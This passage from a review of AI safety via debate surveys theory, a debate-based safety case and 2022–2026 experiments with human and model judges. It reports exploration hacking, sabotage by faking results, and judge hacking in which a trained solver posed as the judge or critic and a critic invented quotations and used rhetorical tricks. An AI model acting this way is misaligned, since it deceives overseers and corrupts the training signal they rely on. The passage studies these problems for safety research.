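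The main theorem in an earlier preprint of the proof contained an error caused by the way it defined stability. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and fixed the error, and the corrected version appeared in July 2026. The proof shows that a good strategy for Bob exists but gives no practical way to find it, because the procedure for constructing it needs access to the correct answers. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) offers a simpler protocol with a stronger, worst-case guarantee, but it covers exactly the same class of stable problems.

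Beth Barnes, who had helped identify the problem in 2020, commented on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post. She was impressed by the technical work but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for schemes that split up questions. In her view, the difficulty had always been telling honest long arguments from obfuscated ones, since a judge can avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. She also didn't think the protocol solved the original examples.

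Her objection concerns usefulness more than safety. Under the earlier rules for narrowing a dispute, an obfuscated argument could win, and training would then reward false answers. Under the new rules, such an argument receives little reward, but so does a sound argument with the same structure. This is an improvement if developers prefer no answer to a wrong one. How many correct answers they would lose depends on how many true conclusions have stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and Irving show that such arguments exist when there is enough independent evidence, but not how often people can find that evidence. Mathematical proofs often need every step, so one suggestion is to have software check the mathematical subclaims and to use debate for the rest.

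### Whether models can learn to play

These theorems show which strategies win, but a model still has to learn those strategies. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that learning should be central to scalable oversight theory, which has usually assumed that the AI can already solve the problem.

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train models with prover-estimator debate. The prover and estimator both started as a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They debated answers to reading-comprehension questions about long passages, and larger models stood in for the human judge. The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60% through up to 100 rounds of training. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behavior hardly changed. Runs using models with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better.

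Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the game's incentives and what reinforcement learning can find, but their evidence is too thin to support their claim that the problem is structural rather than a matter of scale. In the sample debate they print, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% even when given the passage. We can learn little about which moves the game rewards from models that can't yet make those moves. The debates were also shallow, and Guan and Hou didn't measure obfuscation. They acknowledge that the result doesn't refute the protocol, but it does show that incentives that are good in theory don't guarantee a usable training signal.

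### What a safety case would still need

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, worked out at UK AISI what a developer would have to show before relying on debate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by faking results. The agent works in an isolated data center that the company resets after each task. The case rests on four claims:

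| Claim | Proposed support | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well | Signs that further training brings little improvement | A way to show that the agent isn't holding back better strategies |
| An agent that plays well is rarely wrong | A proof about the debate protocol, and tests of human judges | Evidence of stability, and of sufficiently reliable judges |
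| The error rate stays low during use | Continued training on debates about the agent's work | A demonstration that the setup works as intended |
| The remaining errors can't cause unacceptable harm | Isolation, resets and repeated checks of the final paper | An analysis of how many bad actions successful sabotage would take |

The first two claims have the largest gaps. A model might avoid a high-reward strategy so that training doesn't reinforce it, for example by never using a good counterargument it wants to hide. Researchers call this exploration hacking, and Buhl and colleagues know of no robust way to rule it out. For the second claim, they leave the space for evidence of stability blank and expect good human judgment to be one of the hardest parts to secure. Prover-estimator debate also lacks cross-examination, so Alice could use the same term in different senses in different subclaims,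 and a judge who sees only the last subclaim might not notice.

The third and fourth claims depend mostly on how the company sets up the agent's work, but they also need the low error rate that the first two are supposed to establish. Both the third and fourth fail in high-stakes settings, where a few mistakes could be disastrous before further training corrects them. Buhl and colleagues conclude that the overall argument "is not strong with current techniques". They want experiments to test, among other things, whether training reliably leads to good play and whether obfuscated arguments occur as often as the theory suggests.

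## What debate experiments have found

Most debate experiments test whether a debate helps a judge reach the right verdict. But the purpose of debate is to train a model, and better verdicts are only a means to that end. Until 2026 there was little evidence on whether training on debates improves a model's answers.

### Debate compared with one-sided advice

Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI argues for an answer and nobody opposes it. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, describes consultancy as a stand-in for ordinary training on human feedback. In the original version, the consultant has to defend a wrong answer half of the time, while in open consultancy it chooses which answer to defend.

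Results from 2022 to 2024 were mixed. In 2022, debates of one or two turns did not significantly help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. In studies from 2023 and 2024, debaters could read a story of several thousand words, while judges saw only the passages the debaters quoted. These judges were more accurate than judges who heard a single consultant. Another 2024 study mostly gave judges the same information as the debaters. Its advantage for debate over consultancy was smaller, and judges who heard a debate did not consistently do better than judges who answered alone. Some of the gains in the story debates therefore probably came from debaters supplying evidence that the judge lacked, rather than from better checking of arguments.

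In experiments from May 2026, Elasky and colleagues hid nothing from the judge. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming problem or an abstract visual puzzle. A second copy of that model said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In the consultancy version, the proposer defended its solution without a critic. The judges' score was macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong solutions, so a judge can't score well by approving everything.

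Debate raised this score by 7 to 16 points over consultancy in three of five pairings of debater and judge, and made no difference in the other two. Most of the improvement came from judges approving wrong solutions less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points. They rejected correct solutions about as often as under consultancy.

In the pairings where debate helped, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the others, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often summarized the critic's remarks instead of checking them. In one of these pairings, Elasky and colleagues found signs of independent checking in 67–82% of the judge's correct verdicts under consultancy, but in only 16–31% once a critic took part. Because there were only five pairings and both conditions failed together, it isn't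 possible to tell whether the critic's advantage or the judge's checking matters more.

Rebuttals rarely changed the verdict. In the pairings where debate helped, judges who saw only the solution and the critic's first response reached the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate 94% to 99% of the time.

In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal added mathematics problems in June 2026 and found that debate beat consultancy in five of eight pairings. In one of the new gains, debate came out ahead only because consultancy made the judge worse. On mathematics, the smaller of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models scored 0.746 as a judge with debate and 0.682 with consultancy, but it scored 0.750 when it saw only the solution.

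The judges may also have deferred to the critic more than they reasoned about its claims. In the stronger of the two Qwen pairings, the judge's recall (a measure of how many cases it gets right) was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Critics tend to be wrong on harder problems, which explains part of the drop, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge was mostly "rubber stamping". The checking rates above cover only correct verdicts, so they could hide this deference.

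Julian Michael, who worked on several of the earlier debate studies, raised a more basic objection in a comment on the update. He argued that the experiment tests a grading aid rather than adversarial debate, because a critic who is free to agree is not an opponent. Elasky and colleagues accepted the description and said they wanted to test both kinds of debate in training.

### People as judges

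Two studies from October 2026 tested the reliability of human judges, one of the largest gaps in the safety case sketch. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue for opposing statements about little-known scientific and technological developments. Participants chose the statement they thought was true, read a debate and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. The accuracy of participants given a single consultant instead of a debate did not change significantly (51.3% to 48.8%).

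Carro and colleagues collected 507 human judgments across five experiments, but the gain comes from only one, which had about 90 participants, judging by the percentages. At that size, the margin of error around 57.6% is about ten points either way. On balance, debate moved judges toward the correct answer, but their final accuracy may have been little better than chance. The debate group also started ten points below the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve.

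In another of the experiments, participants read a debate about one statement and then answered a different question on the same topic. Accuracy was 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% afterward. Carro and colleagues see this as a sign that the benefit carries over to related questions, but the result was not significantly better than guessing.

Accuracy improved most, from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, when Carro and colleagues combined the answers of small groups by a vote that gave more weight to confident participants. Letting groups discuss the debate before answering again did not improve accuracy further.

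Model judges gave mixed results. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, which could be chance, and that of the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%. The larger models already knew most of the answers, so debate had little room to improve their accuracy. When Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to start from a false belief about the topic, debate did not correct it, and accuracy went from 13% to 8%. Panels of seven model judges were not significantly more accurate than panels of three.

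*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) measured how far rhetoric can sway human judges. Two AI debaters argued over a detective story, one accusing the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, one side used a manipulative style, such as needless length, jargon or fallacious reasoning. The truthful and untruthful sides used it equally often. Among 369 participants, verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points toward the side using it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), so a side won about 17 points more often when it used the manipulative style than when its opponent did.

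The average effect of such rhetoric is probably smaller, because Liu and colleagues kept a manipulated debate only if it moved at least one of six model judges toward the manipulated side and moved none away from it. The debates also covered only four stories, and none of the four kinds of manipulation had a statistically significant effect by itself. However, the debaters were only following instructions, and training might produce more effective tricks.

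Participants were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second. This difference is larger than the effect of the rhetoric. But the truthful side spoke first in every debate about two of the stories and second in every debate about the other two, so the difference may exist because the first two stories were easier.

People who correctly identified the manipulated side voted for it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else, so teaching judges to recognize manipulation might help. But participants gave their verdict before they were asked about manipulation, and some may have called a side manipulative because they had already rejected it.

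The two studies are compatible. Carro and colleagues compared verdicts before and after a debate, while Liu and colleagues compared debates with and without manipulation. A debate can help on balance even if rhetoric changes some verdicts. But neither study trained its debaters to win, and such training would reward any style that sways the judge.

### Training a model with a critic

Attempts to train debaters before 2026 had modest results. An effort at Anthropic in 2023 did not significantly improve judge accuracy. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to win debates about stories that the judge couldn't read. The judge's accuracy rose by four points, whereas training a consultant to persuade the judge brought no such improvement. But the researchers assigned each debater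 an answer to defend, so their experiment could not show whether debate teaches a model to give better answers.

The August 2026 study by Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind did test this. The model being trained, called the policy, was comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash and learned to solve competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which was not trained during the experiment. Kenton and colleagues withheld the correct answers from training and used them only to measure accuracy.

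In each debate, the policy played both Alice, who wrote a solution, and Bob, who criticized it. The judge then voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favor, and Bob's was the rest, so six votes for Alice gave her 0.75 and Bob 0.25. For comparison, Kenton and colleagues trained Alice without Bob, using the same judge. They also trained her on the correct answers to estimate how well she could do with a perfect reward signal.

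| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | With further training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge who sees only her solution | 72.6% | Accuracy falls while the reward keeps rising |
| Judge who also sees Bob's critique | 74.7% | Accuracy stays near its peak |
| Correct answers | 77.3% | Accuracy levels off |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training on correct answers. The gain of about two points is small, and it is based on three training runs without a critic, four with one, and one on correct answers. The behavior after the peak matters more in practice, because developers without an answer key can't see the peak.

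Kenton and colleagues also measured how well the judge's verdicts matched the correct answers over the course of training. Without a critic, the judge became steadily less reliable because of judge hacking, which is reward hacking that exploits the judge's errors. Alice learned to insert comments in which she posed as the judge or as Bob, and 30% of the way through training she did this in about 90% of her solutions. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

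With Bob in the game, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Late in training, Alice didn't show the same hacking behaviors, although she still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. Progress was slower than without a critic, partly because half of each training batch went to Bob's role.

Adding a rebuttal from Alice brought no benefit with this judge, which is consistent with what Elasky and colleagues found. Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its reply to under fifty words. With the weakened judge, each additional turn improved reliability, and debate with a rebuttal was nearly as accurate as debate without one had been under the normal judge. Rebuttals may therefore be most useful when the judge can't work out the answer alone, which is the situation scalable oversight is meant for.

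Kenton and colleagues consider the most important open question to be whether the benefit extends to tasks without checkable answers. On subjective tasks, a judge may find it harder to tell a sound argument from a merely plausible or flattering one. They also have not tested whether debate reduces scheming or deception. When they instructed Alice to give wrong answers, training overrode the instruction, but they call this a mild test compared with misaligned behavior that a model has learned. Their accuracy measure does not capture flawed reasoning that reaches the right answer. The judge and the policy were also similar models, whereas a person overseeing a superhuman AI might fail in other ways.

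The debates were also too short for Alice and Bob to narrow their dispute over many rounds, which the theoretical case for debate depends on. Guan and Hou trained small models on a protocol that includes this narrowing, but without success.

### Why the critic needed a word limit

Kenton and colleagues got these results only after limiting Bob's critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words. They report that in preliminary runs without a limit, the critiques grew much longer, Bob won almost every debate, and accuracy collapsed. The judge was biased toward long arguments. Bob also had the advantage of seeing Alice's solution before he wrote, while Alice had to write a solution that would withstand any critique. If the judge rejects nearly every solution, correct and incorrect ones earn almost the same reward, so Alice learns little.

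The word limit applied only to the text Bob showed the judge, and he could reason privately at any length. Even so, 150 words may be too few to explain a subtle mistake, so some errors could get through. Kenton and colleagues expect that, with current models and protocols, training on debate will lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players.

The limit reduced the hacking but did not end it. Bob wrote in bold type and capital letters, and quibbled over the wording of problems. With the weakened judge, he also made up quotations. One version of his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, but doing so lowered his reward, and by late in training he rarely did it. Kenton and colleagues can partly tolerate this because they discard Bob's output after training. They compare his intended role to a defense attorney's, who argues as hard as possible whether or not the client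 is guilty. They admit he fell short of this role because many of his arguments were superficial attempts to sway the judge.

In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues trained Bob using the correct answers, and he learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well. But when they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the truth, he improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were too noisy or the judge was too hard to persuade. A critic that can recognize a wrong solution may therefore still fail to convince the judge, which is a problem for the claim that refuting a lie is easier than telling one.

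Wells and colleagues ran a similar training experiment in 2026, also on mathematics with a weaker judge. According to Kenton and colleagues, the solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious critiques. Both can happen at once because Alice can still improve as long as correct solutions earn somewhat more reward than incorrect ones. Kenton and colleagues note that Wells and colleagues' model could already solve most of the problems before training. They think this is why Wells and colleagues handicapped it by limiting how long it could reason, and they consider their own harder problems more realistic.

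### Whether the critic has to improve

Debate is supposed to keep working as models improve because the critic improves along with the proposer. In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026), Gould and colleagues at the research group Arcadia Alignment tested whether improving the critic makes a difference. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, then imitated the effect of training by favoring the solutions and critiques that did best with a weaker judge.

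On programming problems, favoring the solutions the judge liked most lowered accuracy when there was no critic, a sign that the judge was being fooled. Adding an ordinary critic reversed the effect. Also favoring the most effective critiques made no clear difference. Rebuttals helped on programming problems and visual puzzles but reduced accuracy on formal mathematical proofs, where giving the proposer more time to think helped more than debate.

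In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, by contrast, debate with a critic that did not learn did no better than training without a critic. They concluded that Alice and Bob have to train together.

The Arcadia result is weaker evidence about training. The main experiments used 28 questions, and the critics had no private reasoning, so they often raised several false objections before finding a real flaw. Selecting among existing answers also can't reveal a trick that the model would discover only through long training. Arcadia Alignment suggests that a stronger critic might start to matter once the proposer has learned to fool a fixed one. This could explain the disagreement, since Alice had many more training steps to learn to fool a critic, but neither group has tested this explanation.
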